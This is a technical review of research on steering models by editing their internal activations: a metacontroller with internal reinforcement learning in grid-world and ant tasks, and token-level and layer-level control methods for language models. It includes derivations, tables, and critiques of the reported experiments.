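To find out why switches align with subgoals, Kobayashi and colleagues varied the penalty weight $\alpha$ and compared the solutions that training reached. They plotted two quantities. The rate $R$ is the divergence of the proposed codes from the standard normal, which measures how much information the codes carry. The distortion $D$ is the error in predicting the expert's actions. Training minimises

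$$D + \alpha R$$

With distortion on the horizontal axis and rate on the vertical, all points with the same loss lie on a line of slope $-1/\alpha$. The best solution is the point where the lowest such line touches the curve of achievable results. On a smooth curve, each change in $\alpha$ moves that point a little. If the curve has a sharp corner, lines with a wide range of slopes touch it at the same point.

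The table uses invented distortions to show how a corner in the rate-distortion curve can favour one code per subgoal. Its two lowest rates are the minimums calculated earlier for naming a whole pretraining task and for naming its three subgoals separately. The third rate is also invented.

| New code | Rate | Distortion | Loss at α = 0.05 | Loss at α = 0.3 | Loss at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
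| Once per task | 2.8 | 12 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 14.8 |
| Once per subgoal | 4.2 | 6 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| At every step | 40 | 4 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 |

Here one code per subgoal gives the lowest loss for every $\alpha$ from about 0.06 to 4.3, because it halves distortion from 12 to 6 while adding only 1.4 nats.

The curves for the frozen base models had this kind of gap in both environments. At the rate where switches began to align with subgoals, a little extra information greatly reduced the prediction error. This also explains how the metacontroller could find subgoals without careful tuning of $\alpha$. The reinforcement learning experiments still relied on some outside guidance, because the researchers chose the training settings, including $\alpha$, by how well the resulting agents performed on the test task.

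### When the base model can change too

When Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the experiment while training the base model together with the metacontroller, the gap disappeared. For most values of $\alpha$, the gate opened only once, at the start of the episode, and one code controlled the whole episode.

In the invented table, joint training would change the first row. If the upper layers can adapt, they can learn to treat an early code as the name of a whole task, such as "0-1, then 4-5, then 2-3", and use their own memory to carry it out. Suppose this lowers the first row's distortion to 6. One code per task then beats one code per subgoal at every $\alpha$, because it predicts equally well and needs less information.

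A frozen base model cannot adapt to the codes in this way. Pretraining has fixed how its upper layers respond to an edit, so the decoder has to find matrices that work with those responses. One matrix can produce a short sequence, as the labelled grid-world controllers did with pairs of colours. But the second colour of a pair never varied in pretraining, so the base model could supply it. The order of the pairs did vary, so a held matrix would have to make the frozen layers follow one of several familiar orders.

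The comparison changes different things in the two environments. In the grid world, the jointly trained base model started from random weights, so it lacked both separate pretraining and freezing, and the absence of either could explain the failure. For the ant, the researchers started the base model from its pretrained weights and then let them change. The ant result is a cleaner test because the two conditions differ only in freezing. It suggests that pretraining does not preserve a useful arrangement once the joint objective can alter it.

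The researchers picked one pretrained model at random for these curves and trained ten metacontrollers from different random starts at each value of $\alpha$. They used a single base model because the curves of different base models lie in different places, and averaging them would have hidden the gap. Plotting separate curves for all ten base models would have avoided this problem and shown whether the gap is typical.

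They also judged by hand whether each switching pattern matched the subgoals. An automatic score against the known boundaries would have made this judgement unnecessary. In the grid world, they used a different gate for this analysis, based on the Gumbel-Sigmoid trick, which adds random noise before the gate's final squashing function so that training works with approximate samples of an on-off switch. This gate gave a cleaner curve, but it also encourages values near 0 and 1 more directly than the gate in the main experiments.

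### Was the hierarchy already in the base model?

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that pretraining builds a representation that fits lasting actions well, and that discovering these actions requires freezing the base model. Whether the base model was frozen or trained jointly with the metacontroller, the recordings contained the same subgoals and the metacontroller had the same form. But the switches aligned with subgoals only when the base model was frozen. This rules out the simplest objection, that the task's built-in subgoals are enough to produce the alignment on their own.

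The recordings still influenced the result, because both the base model and the metacontroller learned from behaviour that was already organised by subgoals. This made any hierarchy the frozen model may contain unusually easy to learn.

The information penalty also contributed. Switching aligned with subgoals only for some values of $\alpha$, so the same frozen model supports other ways of dividing an episode. The model makes the subgoal-aligned division efficient under a suitable penalty.

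The most direct test of whether the hierarchy came from pretraining would be to train the metacontroller on a frozen, untrained base model. None of the three reported controls does this. The first keeps the pretrained model frozen and forces the gate open at every step, the second is the joint training described above, and the third adapts CompILE, an older method for dividing recordings into segments, by attaching it to a sequence model that starts from the pretrained weights. The evidence that pretraining matters therefore comes mainly from the labelled controllers, which generally worked better in grid-world models with longer pretraining.

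An untrained base model would probably fail simply because no matrix inserted into a random network will make an ant walk. A more informative control would be a frozen model that can walk and navigate but was pretrained on recordings without lasting destinations, such as those of an expert whose target changed at random every few steps. If a metacontroller trained on the usual recordings to steer this model still switched at subgoals, it would have learned the boundaries largely from those recordings. Otherwise, the case that the original base model learned the hierarchy in pretraining would be much stronger.

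The existing results support the narrower claim that one edit to the base model's activations, held over time, can select a subgoal, and that the later layers respond in a way that makes one code per subgoal an efficient description of the expert. The results do not show that the base model marks the end of a subgoal. The metacontroller could detect the end itself, since it has its own memory and a trained switching unit, and the observations show when the agent enters a coloured cell. In terms of options, the frozen model supplies much of the policy $\pi$, but the ending rule $\beta$ may belong entirely to the metacontroller.

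### Publication and replication

Kobayashi and colleagues released the work as a preprint in December 2025. It is also listed on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but the listing does not show whether it is a main-conference or workshop paper. Workshops often review papers less strictly, so the listing alone is weak evidence of how closely reviewers examined the experiments.

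There appears to be no published independent replication, but there is an open implementation. Ecosyste.ms' *metacontroller*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects, dates the repository to 27 December 2025. It credits one contributor with fixing an error that had left the previous code out of the switching unit's inputs, and another with first getting the program to work on BabyAI, a different grid-world task.

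The later project description for *metacontroller* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, goes further and credits a contributor with "replicating interpretable temporal segmentation" on BabyAI. It gives no success rates, switch counts or comparison with a jointly trained model. The software also offers an optional loss term from H-Net, an architecture that divides sequences into chunks. Kobayashi and colleagues did not use this term. If the BabyAI result relied on it, that result would not test whether sparse switching arises without one. Work on the coloured-cell environment is ongoing, according to the PyPI description.

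## Reinforcement learning over activation edits

The metacontroller's encoder uses information from later in the sequence, which an agent doesn't have while it is acting. After the discovery stage, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore remove the encoder and train a new policy that chooses controller codes using only past information. They call this method internal RL. They tested it on the reordered colour-visiting tasks, which give a single reward at the end.

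### The algorithm

Reinforcement learning trains only the new policy. The base model, decoder and switching unit stay fixed and count as part of the environment. The policy samples a code, and the base model then acts under that code until the switching unit's gate opens.

During the discovery stage, the gate could take any value from 0 to 1. Internal RL turns it into a binary switch with a threshold of 0.5. When the gate's value reaches the threshold, a new code completely replaces the old one. Otherwise the old code stays unchanged.

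```
for each batch:
    for each episode:
        e ← lower layers(first observation)
        until the episode ends:
            z ← draw a code from policy(e, policy memory)
            repeat:
                U ← decoder(z)
                action ← draw from upper layers(e + U e)
                observation, reward ← environment(action)
                e ← lower layers(observation)
                gate ← switching unit(e, z, switch memory)
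            until gate ≥ 0.5 or the episode ends
    compare each episode's final reward with the batch average
    make codes from better episodes more likely, others less likely
```

The inner loop of the published pseudocode does not check whether the episode has ended. As written, it could keep sending actions to a finished episode, so the omission is probably an error in the write-up.

The policy is a single-layer state-space model. It has its own memory because the activation at one layer may not contain everything relevant from earlier steps. In the pseudocode, the policy reads an activation only when it chooses a code, so its memory updates once per code rather than once per move.

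Two random cells on the grid world's 7 by 7 board are about 4.7 moves apart on average, so a direct route through the twelve colours of the test task takes about 56 moves. If the gate opens only at the end of each subgoal, the policy makes six choices along that route, and the frozen model makes all 56 moves.

The information penalty from the discovery stage also helps with exploration. It pulled the proposed codes towards the standard normal distribution, so the decoder can probably turn a random draw from that distribution into a useful edit. A new policy can therefore produce purposeful walks even when its codes are almost random. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that learning would be much harder for a policy that added its own vector to the residual stream, because it would have to control 256 continuous numbers at every step.

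### What the final reward changes

The learning rule is a variant of GRPO that compares each episode with a whole batch of episodes in different random layouts, not only with others from the same start. The advantage of episode $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch, and $\delta$ is a small constant, such as 0.001, that prevents division by zero. Every code in an episode receives the same advantage.

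In a batch of 1,024 episodes with a single success, the advantage is about 31 for the successful episode and about −0.03 for each failure. If half the episodes succeed, the advantages are close to 1 and −1. If none succeed, they are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the batch. The normalisation therefore gives a rare success a large weight, which also reinforces any actions in that episode that did not contribute to the success.

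The policy update limits how far one batch can move the policy. Let $\rho_m$ be the probability of the episode's $m$-th code under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the episode. The usual objective, from PPO, is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_m \min\big(\rho_m A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_m, 1-c, 1+c)\,A\big)\Big]$$

where clipping keeps $\rho_m$ within a distance $c$ of 1. Once the policy has made a good code sufficiently more likely, or a bad code sufficiently less likely, the objective stops rewarding further change.

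Kobayashi and colleagues print a formula that takes the minimum before multiplying by the advantage, rather than after. This would cause problems for failed episodes because if, for example, a bad code had become twice as likely, the objective would be flat and would not push the code's probability back down. The two formulas have the same gradient when $\rho_m = 1$, so the difference would not matter if the researchers used each batch for only one update.

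### How often random codes succeed

Choosing uniformly among the four grid-world subgoals six times, with perfect execution and timing, completes the test task once in 4,096 episodes on average. The table compares this success rate with the rates for less reliable codes and with the estimated rate of one in a million for sampling single moves from the pretrained model.

| Grid-world exploration | Chance per episode | Successes per batch of 1,024 | Batches per success |
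|---|---|---|---|
| Codes that always work | 1 in 4,096 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Codes that work half the time | 1 in 262,144 | 0.004 | 256 |
| Codes that work 40% of the time | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 977 |
| Single moves (reported estimate) | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 977 |

The top row is idealised rather than measured. Real codes sometimes miss their subgoal, the gate can open at the wrong moment, and random draws may not select the four subgoals equally often. The third row shows that if codes reached their subgoal only 40% of the time, choosing among them at random would find rewards no faster than sampling single moves.

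The success rate rises quickly once the policy has learned a little. If the chance of choosing each correct subgoal rises from a quarter to a half, the chance of getting all six right rises from one in 4,096 to one in 64. A batch then contains about 16 successes.

The test sequence also makes learning easier than its length suggests. It runs 0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, and then 0-1 and 2-3 again. Each subgoal always has the same successor, so the policy only needs to learn how to start and what follows each of the four subgoals, without distinguishing the first visit to 0-1 from the second. A random policy still has to make six correct draws to earn its first reward.

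Under the same ideal assumptions, the ant would reach four subgoals in a row about once in $4^4 = 256$ episodes, which is the size of one of its batches. The estimate of one in a million is the same for every environment, and it is too low for the ant. In the earlier test of individual codes, the unedited ant went from colour 0 to colour 1 in 10% of attempts, although that transition was missing from pretraining. If the other two missing transitions are about as likely, and the ant visits the right colour first about a quarter of the time, it should complete the test task roughly once in 4,000 episodes.

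### The learning curves

Internal RL reached a high success rate on the test task in both environments. None of the four baselines learned the task within a million episodes. The curves show the median and interquartile range of 30 runs, which used three metacontrollers for each of ten pretrained models.

| Method | What the final reward trains | A new choice comes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal RL | Policy over codes | When the gate opens | High success |
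| Low-level actions | The sequence model itself | At every step | Fails to learn |
| Forced switching | Policy over codes | At every step | Starts well, does not improve |
| Joint training | Policy over codes | When the gate opens | Stays near zero |
| Adapted CompILE | Policy over codes | At inferred segment boundaries | Stays near zero |

Low-level reinforcement learning starts from the same pretrained models but uses no metacontroller. The models kept reproducing the action sequences in their training data and did not try new combinations of subgoals. In the grid world, they failed mostly because rewards were so rare. At a success rate of one in a million episodes, a run of a million episodes has a 37% chance of producing no reward.

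The explanation may be different in the ant environment. If the unedited ant succeeds about once in 4,000 episodes, a million episodes would contain about 250 rewards without any learning. A failure would then come more from the difficulty of assigning credit to hundreds of torque settings than from the difficulty of finding the first reward. Separate starting success rates for the two environments would have shown which explanation applies.

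Kobayashi and colleagues describe internal RL as many orders of magnitude faster than standard fine-tuning. Since the baselines never learned the task, their learning time is unknown, and the learning curves give only a lower limit on the speedup. In the idealised grid-world calculation, exploring with codes finds the first reward about 244 times faster than exploring with single moves. Any larger speedup would have to arise after the first reward.

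It is also unclear how long the training ran. The grid-world settings list 100,000 training steps with batches of 1,024, which would be about 102 million episodes if each step used a new batch. The reported failures are from the first million episodes, and a low-level learner might behave differently after a hundred rewards than after one.

The success rate after joint training stayed near zero, as expected given that joint training had collapsed to a single early switch in the discovery stage. This was true even for the ant, whose jointly trained model started from pretrained weights.

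### Why forced switching starts well and stalls

When the gate is held fully open, the policy must choose a new code at every step. Kobayashi and colleagues removed the temporal gate during the discovery stage too, so that the metacontroller could adapt to this.

Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the curves show that internal RL starts with the highest success rate and that forced switching also starts high. Random changes to the residual stream can therefore lead to rewards even when the codes don't last. This may be because the frozen model continues a course the agent has begun. If a random code turns the agent towards red, its next few moves look like those of an expert heading for red, so the model predicts more moves towards red. Later codes might often leave this course unchanged.

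Forced switching nevertheless failed to turn its early successes into a better policy. Since it was already earning rewards, it did not fail for lack of a first reward, which suggests the problem was credit assignment rather than exploration. After a successful grid-world episode of 56 moves, the learning rule reinforces 56 codes under forced switching, most of which may have had little to do with the success, while internal RL reinforces about six. For the ant, forced switching could reinforce several hundred codes and internal RL four.

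The variance argument predicts a contrast of this kind but may not explain all of it. If only the number of noise terms changed, a grid-world policy with nine times as many choices would need roughly nine times as many episodes to estimate its gradient equally well. That would slow learning considerably but might not prevent it. Kobayashi and colleagues did not measure gradient variance in these runs.

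The codes themselves may also be worse. A metacontroller trained without a gate can send a small correction at every step, so its codes need not represent whole subgoals. The policy then has to coordinate a long series of codes to reach one colour. Another test could use the fully trained metacontroller, whose codes last for many steps, and force the policy to choose a new code at every step only during reinforcement learning. If learning still stalled, the frequency of choice would be the more likely cause.

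### How fair the comparisons are

Each environment has only one test sequence. The curves therefore show that internal RL can discover one new order by trial and error, but not how often it would succeed on the many other orders the same subgoals allow, or whether a policy trained on one order would learn the next one faster.

CompILE is the only baseline from earlier work on discovering subtasks, and its failure is surprising given its earlier results. *CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) trained the method on recordings of three consecutive tasks in a 10 by 10 grid world, then gave a reinforcement learning agent the discovered skills in addition to the ordinary moves. With a reward only at the end, this was the only agent that learned to pick up three or five objects in the required order, although the published curves show one representative run for each setting.

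In adapting CompILE, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the discrete codes of the original experiments with eight continuous numbers. They also replaced its separate skill policies with their own sequence model, which the codes steer through a linear controller. The CompILE module reads the raw observations, not the residual stream. These choices make the architectures more alike, but the result is therefore little evidence of how well the original CompILE would perform.

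Kipf and colleagues warned that a policy with memory might learn to ignore its code. Their original skill policies had no memory, on the assumption that the current observation contained everything relevant. The adapted version attaches CompILE to a pretrained sequence model with memory, and it seems to have let the pretrained weights change during training. Joint training collapsed under similar conditions. Running CompILE on a frozen model would show whether the problem is how it divides recordings or training the pretrained weights.

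Timing is another difference. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) explains that CompILE's model of behaviour draws a duration together with each skill, whereas an option checks at every step whether to stop. The duration comes from a Poisson distribution concentrated near a preset average. Kobayashi and colleagues list a prior switching rate of 10 for both environments. If this is the expected segment length, it suits the grid world, where visiting two colours takes about nine moves. It is probably too short for the ant, which has up to 500 steps to visit four colours.

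Once the agent is acting, it has to decide when to end a skill without knowing the future. Kipf and colleagues trained a separate termination policy to do this, but the description of the adapted CompILE baseline does not mention one. In the grid world, CompILE was also trained for 32,000 steps, half as many as the metacontroller.

The selection of settings was more even-handed. For every method, the researchers chose the learning rate and discovery settings with the best median result across the 30 runs. Internal RL had seven penalty weights to choose from, and CompILE had 72 combinations of settings. The reported results come from the same runs used to choose the settings, so they are all somewhat optimistic, and tuning this way requires access to rewards on the test task. But a bias of this size could hardly turn a success rate near zero into a high one.

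The plot shows only the median and a shaded band, so a quarter of the runs, about seven out of 30, can fall below the band without appearing. The runs also share ten base models, so they are not 30 independent tests of whether pretraining produces a model that the method can control.

The ant's results are divided by the expert's success rate of 0.7, so a plotted value of 0.9 means the ant completed the task in 63% of episodes. This does not change the order of the methods, but it makes the ant's results look closer to perfect than they are.

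Internal RL also benefits from training that the low-level baseline does not receive. Before it receives any reward, the grid-world metacontroller processes about 33 million recordings, counting repeats, compared with 262 million in pretraining. For the ant, the figures are about 4 million and 105 million. The horizontal axis of the learning curves shows only reinforcement learning episodes, so it excludes this earlier training.

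The ant's extra recordings were also cleaner than those used in pretraining, which was not the case in the grid world. A fairer low-level baseline for the ant would first continue pretraining on the clean recordings. This model would probably walk more steadily, but it might also follow the familiar orders more closely, because the clean recordings contain no others. Forced switching, joint training and CompILE all had the cleaner recordings and still failed, so clean data alone cannot explain the success of internal RL.

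Kobayashi and colleagues leave out three informative comparisons. They analyse a policy that chooses codes but learns through the low-level actions, but they do not include it among the baselines. Including it would test the variance argument directly, because the metacontroller and exploration would be the same. A policy that chose among the four labelled controllers would show how much performance is lost through unsupervised discovery. A policy that held a steering vector until the gate opened would show whether the codes need to produce matrices.

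The low-level baseline might also do much better with intermediate rewards. In Kipf and colleagues' experiments, a low-level agent without pretraining failed on most tasks when it was rewarded only at the end. When it was rewarded for every completed subtask, it learned in fewer episodes than the agent with CompILE's skills. The advantage of acting through lasting codes may therefore be large mainly where nobody can reward partial progress.

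The open implementation *metacontroller-pytorch* includes a loss function for internal RL and an evolutionary alternative to it. Its project page reports no results from learning with rewards, so it does not yet provide evidence on how robust the learning curves are.

### From small simulations to larger models

Kobayashi and colleagues leave larger models and tasks to future work and name reasoning in language models as a particularly promising application. They also advise care in interpreting the large advantage over the baselines. One reason for care is that the exploration calculation relies on a short list of reusable subgoals, and random codes become much less efficient as the list grows. With forty equally likely subgoals instead of four, six correct choices in a row would occur about once in 4.1 billion episodes.

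A language model would start with a more informed choice, since pretraining makes some next steps much more likely than others. It can also hold a subgoal without any activation edit. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent should keep the same written subgoal over several tool calls, until the subgoal is complete or no longer appropriate. The small models in the colour-visiting tasks cannot write subgoals because they output only moves or torques and predicted observations. In a language model, a controller that edits activations would have to outperform both written subgoals and ordinary token-by-token learning.

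## Language-model experiments that choose a new edit at each token

Some controllers for language models choose a new edit at every token. In token-level feedback control, the controller reads an activation $x_t$ and computes an edit $u_t$ from it. The edited model then produces a token $y_t$, and the next activation depends on everything so far:

$$u_t = \pi(x_t), \qquad y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, u_{\le t}), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(y_{\le t}, u_{\le t})$$

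If an edit has too little effect, the controller can detect this from $x_{t+1}$ and make the next edit stronger. A schedule of edits fixed in advance (open-loop control) cannot adjust in this way.

Kong and others (2024) brought a control perspective to activation editing with a method called RE-Control. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-Control as using a learned value function, which acts as a critic, to guide edits to hidden states.

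Choosing a new edit at each token makes credit assignment hard, because a 500-token answer can involve 500 choices and only one reward. Forced switching causes a similar problem in the colour-visiting tasks.

### Choosing a feature by reinforcement learning

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that picks one sparse-autoencoder feature at each token. Each feature $j$ in the autoencoder's dictionary has a direction $d_j$ in the residual stream, and the edit adds that direction:

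$$\tilde x_t = x_t + c\, d_j$$

The state is the activation $x_t$ at one layer, and the action is the choice of feature $j$. The reward depends on the finished answer, for example 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The policy is a two-layer network that scores about 16,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 2B. It samples a feature during training and takes the highest-scoring one during evaluation.

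Training uses PPO with a critic. Each choice in an answer receives the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that token. A mask first limits the policy to a small set of features, such as frequently active ones, then adds others as they become active in the answer.

The direction of the edit depends on the state, while its strength $c$ is constant. Cho and colleagues tried three ways of varying the strength from token to token, and all did worse than a constant strength, scoring 42% to 45% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with about 50%.

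| Task | Success means | Tokens generated | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Correct choice | 1 | 52.06% | 55.37% | 3.31 |
| MMLU-Pro | Correct choice | 1 | 30.30% | 30.49% | 0.19 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Unbiased choice | 1 | 60.17% | 65.86% | 5.69 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Unbiased choice | 1 | 84.38% | 84.85% | 0.47 |
| GSM8K | Correct number | Up to 1,024 | 54.62% | 55.65% | 1.03 |
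| HarmBench | Refusing a harmful request | Up to 32 | 41.46% | 49.12% | 7.66 |
| XSTest | Not refusing a harmless request | Up to 32 | 86.35% | 87.62% | 1.27 |

On the multiple-choice tasks, the model generates a single token, so the policy makes one choice and has no sequence to control. Most of the MMLU gain comes from fixing the answer format. In a matched run, restricting the unedited model to the letters A to D raised its score from 51.5% to 55.19%. The learned policy reached 55.55%, 0.36 points higher.

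HarmBench does involve a sequence of choices, but the gain on it is hard to interpret. The same refusal classifier supplied the training reward and the test score, so the policy may have learned only to raise the classifier's score. The unedited model's score also had a standard deviation of 9.05 points across three seeds, larger than the gain. Always amplifying the most active feature scored 48.03% and achieved about 86% of the learned policy's gain.

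The gain was about one point on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that is the best test of long sequences. Cho and colleagues do not compare the policy with holding one feature for the whole answer, which would show whether choosing again at each token helped. They acknowledge that methods with static edits can match or exceed their accuracy with less computation, and present the record of chosen features as their main contribution.

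That record shows broad use of features on GSM8K and heavy use of a few refusal features on HarmBench. Cho and colleagues also trained separate GSM8K policies at layers 10 and 20 and looked for points where the choice of feature determined whether the same text led to a right or wrong answer. In their examples, the layer-10 features concerned notation and surface wording, while the layer-20 features concerned more abstract matters, such as plan structure.

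This pattern fits the idea that abstract and concrete processing happen at different depths in a network. However, the evidence for it comes from selected examples and automatically generated descriptions of features, and Cho and colleagues report that the descriptions alone have limited predictive value. A feature whose label mentions planning may not carry a plan from one token to the next.

They also tested policies on tasks not used to train them. The MMLU policy scored 31.01% on GSM8K, which they report as 10.31 points below the unedited model. That implies an unedited score of 41.32%, but their main results give 54.62%. They attribute such differences to using a baseline for the layer where each policy acts, but an unedited model's score should not depend on the layer. The HarmBench policy's reported gain of 1.27 points on XSTest is also inconsistent with the main results, where the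 unedited model has the same score as the policy, 86.35%.

Training takes 0.5 to 5.5 hours on an A100 graphics processor for each combination of task and layer. The added networks increase the parameter count by less than 4% and slow generation by 8% to 9%. Gaps in the autoencoder's dictionary also limit the method. It gained only 0.22 points on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, which Cho and colleagues attribute to poor coverage of facts.

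On a larger model, LLaMA-3.1 8B, most gains were about a point or less. HarmBench refusals rose from 0.71% to 6.07%, but the XSTest score fell by 1.90 points. Editing several layers of Gemma raised its HarmBench score to 87.14%, but made it impossible to attribute each change to a single feature.

### A separate vector for each position

Entesari and colleagues edit the model just before its output layer, where a matrix $W$ turns the hidden state $h_t$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Their method, MISVO, adds a vector $u_t$ at each position $t$:

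$$\pi_u(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(h_t + u_t) + b\big)$$

An edit at this point does not pass through any of the model's layers, so it can affect later hidden states only by changing which tokens the model generates. Success with such edits is therefore weak evidence that the layers turn an abstract goal into concrete actions.

For each prompt, MISVO generates a batch of answers, scores them, adjusts the vectors, and repeats. It uses feedback only between batches. Within an answer, the control is open-loop, because $u_t$ depends on the position and not on the activation or the words so far.

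Without a limit on the edits, this search could produce text that scores well but is very unlike the model's normal output. The ideal objective therefore subtracts a penalty for deviation from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of deviation. Writing out the divergence and combining the two terms gives

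$$-\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^\star) + \lambda \log Z, \qquad q^\star(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The divergence is smallest when $q = q^\star$, so the ideal distribution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\lambda}$ and rescales.

Position-specific vectors generally cannot produce this distribution. Suppose an answer has two tokens, A or B followed by "yes" or "no", and the original model assigns all four answers equal probability. The reward is 1 for "A yes" and "B no" and 0 for the other two. At $\lambda = 1$, the ideal distribution makes "yes" more likely after A and less likely after B, which raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.73.

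MISVO has only one vector for the second position, so in this example it must make "yes" more likely after both letters or after neither. If it changes the probability of A to $\frac{1}{2}+a$ and that of "yes" to $\frac{1}{2}+b$, the average reward rises by $2ab$, but the divergence penalty is at least $2a^2 + 2b^2$. The penalty exceeds the gain for any nonzero change, so the best vectors are zero. A feedback controller could do better because the second activation can reveal whether the model wrote A or B.

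A vocabulary also usually contains many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so $Wu_t$ can produce only some of the possible changes to the token scores. Even at a single position with fixed preceding text, there are many token distributions that no edit can produce.

Calculating the exact penalty's gradient is also difficult, because changing an early token changes the contexts in which all later tokens appear. Entesari and colleagues replace it with a quadratic approximation. For small edits with fixed preceding text,

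$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_u \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, u_t^\top F_t\, u_t, \qquad F_t = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

where $p$ contains the original token probabilities. There is no linear term because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at $u_t = 0$. The quantity $u_t^\top F_t u_t$ is the variance of the score changes $Wu_t$ when tokens follow the original probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score therefore costs nothing, as it should, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

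With two equally likely tokens, raising one score by 1 gives a variance of 0.25 and an approximate divergence of 0.125, compared with an exact divergence of 0.111. If the raised token starts with a probability of 1%, the approximate divergence is 0.005 and the exact one is about 0.010. The approximation can be too high or too low, and Entesari and colleagues guarantee its accuracy only near zero.

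MISVO averages $F_t$ over the first batch, which comes from the unedited model, and keeps the result $\bar F_t$ fixed. Each update is

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\,(g_t - \lambda \bar F_t u_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_t$ is a REINFORCE estimate of how the edit affects reward. The estimate compares each answer with the average of the others in its batch.

The experiments compare MISVO with two other methods. Best-of-N samples many answers from the unedited model and keeps the best. AISP, an earlier method, adds random perturbations at the same place as MISVO and weights them by reward. All three methods had the same number of samples per prompt, either 256 or 1,024. The preference task used 500 prompts and a learned reward model, and the code task used 120 programming problems and unit tests.

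| Task and model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Preference, Gemma3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Preference, Llama3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Preference, Phi 4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Code, LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Code, Gemma3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Code, Llama3 8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

Entesari and colleagues report that MISVO had the highest mean in six of seven settings, including a tie with Best-of-N on Llama3 code. The scores are for the best answer found at any point in the search, so they don't measure the quality of a typical answer from the final edited model. The same rewards guided the search and scored its results, which favours methods that exploit flaws in the reward model.

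On LFM2.5, the average reward within each batch rose during the search, so the vectors were improving the model's output as well as adding variety. MISVO's penalty also appears to help. On 100 preference prompts, MISVO scored 9.60 with a measured divergence of 47.5 nats, while steering without a penalty scored 9.31 with 162.2 nats. An ordinary penalty on vector length kept the divergence below 1 nat but scored only 8.39, less than Best-of-N at 8.89.

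"Minimally invasive" is accurate only compared with some other steering methods. Best-of-256 returns any answer at most 256 times as often as the distribution it samples from, so its divergence from that distribution is at most $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$ nats. The measured divergence of 47.5 nats suggests a much larger change, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the measurement averages over contexts written by the unedited model.

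MISVO also took about twice as long as Best-of-N for the same number of samples, 49 seconds per prompt against 24 on LFM2.5 and 167 against 79 on Gemma3. It needed about three times the memory, 38.8 GB against 12.2 GB on Gemma3. With equal time, Best-of-N could have drawn roughly twice as many answers, and the experiments don't show which method would then do better. MISVO needs the extra time and memory for every prompt because it fits new vectors each time.

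### Planning edits across layers

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) adapts the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering. The adapted method, A-LQR, uses a linear approximation of the network to plan a series of edits. It measures how strongly an activation expresses a feature, such as non-toxic language, and pushes that strength towards a target.

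Suppose a single number $d_k$ gives the deviation from the target at layer $k$. The next layer multiplies it by $a_k$, and the controller adds an edit $u_k$:

$$d_{k+1} = a_k d_k + u_k$$

The controller minimises the final squared deviation plus the squared edits, here with equal weight. It works backwards from the last layer, where $S = 1$, and computes

$$K_k = \frac{a_k S_{k+1}}{S_{k+1}+1}, \qquad S_k = \frac{a_k^2 S_{k+1}}{S_{k+1}+1}$$

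Here $S_k$ is the future penalty per unit of squared deviation at layer $k$, and the best edit is $u_k = -K_k d_k$. The full method uses matrices in place of these numbers and can also penalise deviations at intermediate layers.

Both examples below start with a deviation of −6, allow two edits, and have $a_1 = 1$. The second transition preserves the remaining error in one example and doubles it in the other.

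| Second transition | First edit | Deviation after it | Second edit | Final deviation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves the error ($a_2 = 1$) | 2 | −4 | 2 | −2 | 12 |
| Doubles the error ($a_2 = 2$) | 4 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 24 |

When the error is going to double, the controller makes a larger edit early, because waiting for the second opportunity would raise the cost from 24 to 72. A method that chooses each layer's edit separately cannot make this calculation.

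The time steps in this calculation are layers, so all the edits in the table happen while the model computes a single token. Skifstad and colleagues apply the controller afresh at each token and don't plan for later ones. If the next token starts with a deviation of −3, each edit is half as large.

In the language model, the edit at layer $k$ is

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\, K_k v_k$$

where $z_k$ is the activation, $v_k$ a feature direction found by the contrastive method and $\beta_k^*$ the target strength. Expanding the brackets gives a constant vector plus the rank-one linear controller $-K_k v_k v_k^\top z_k$.

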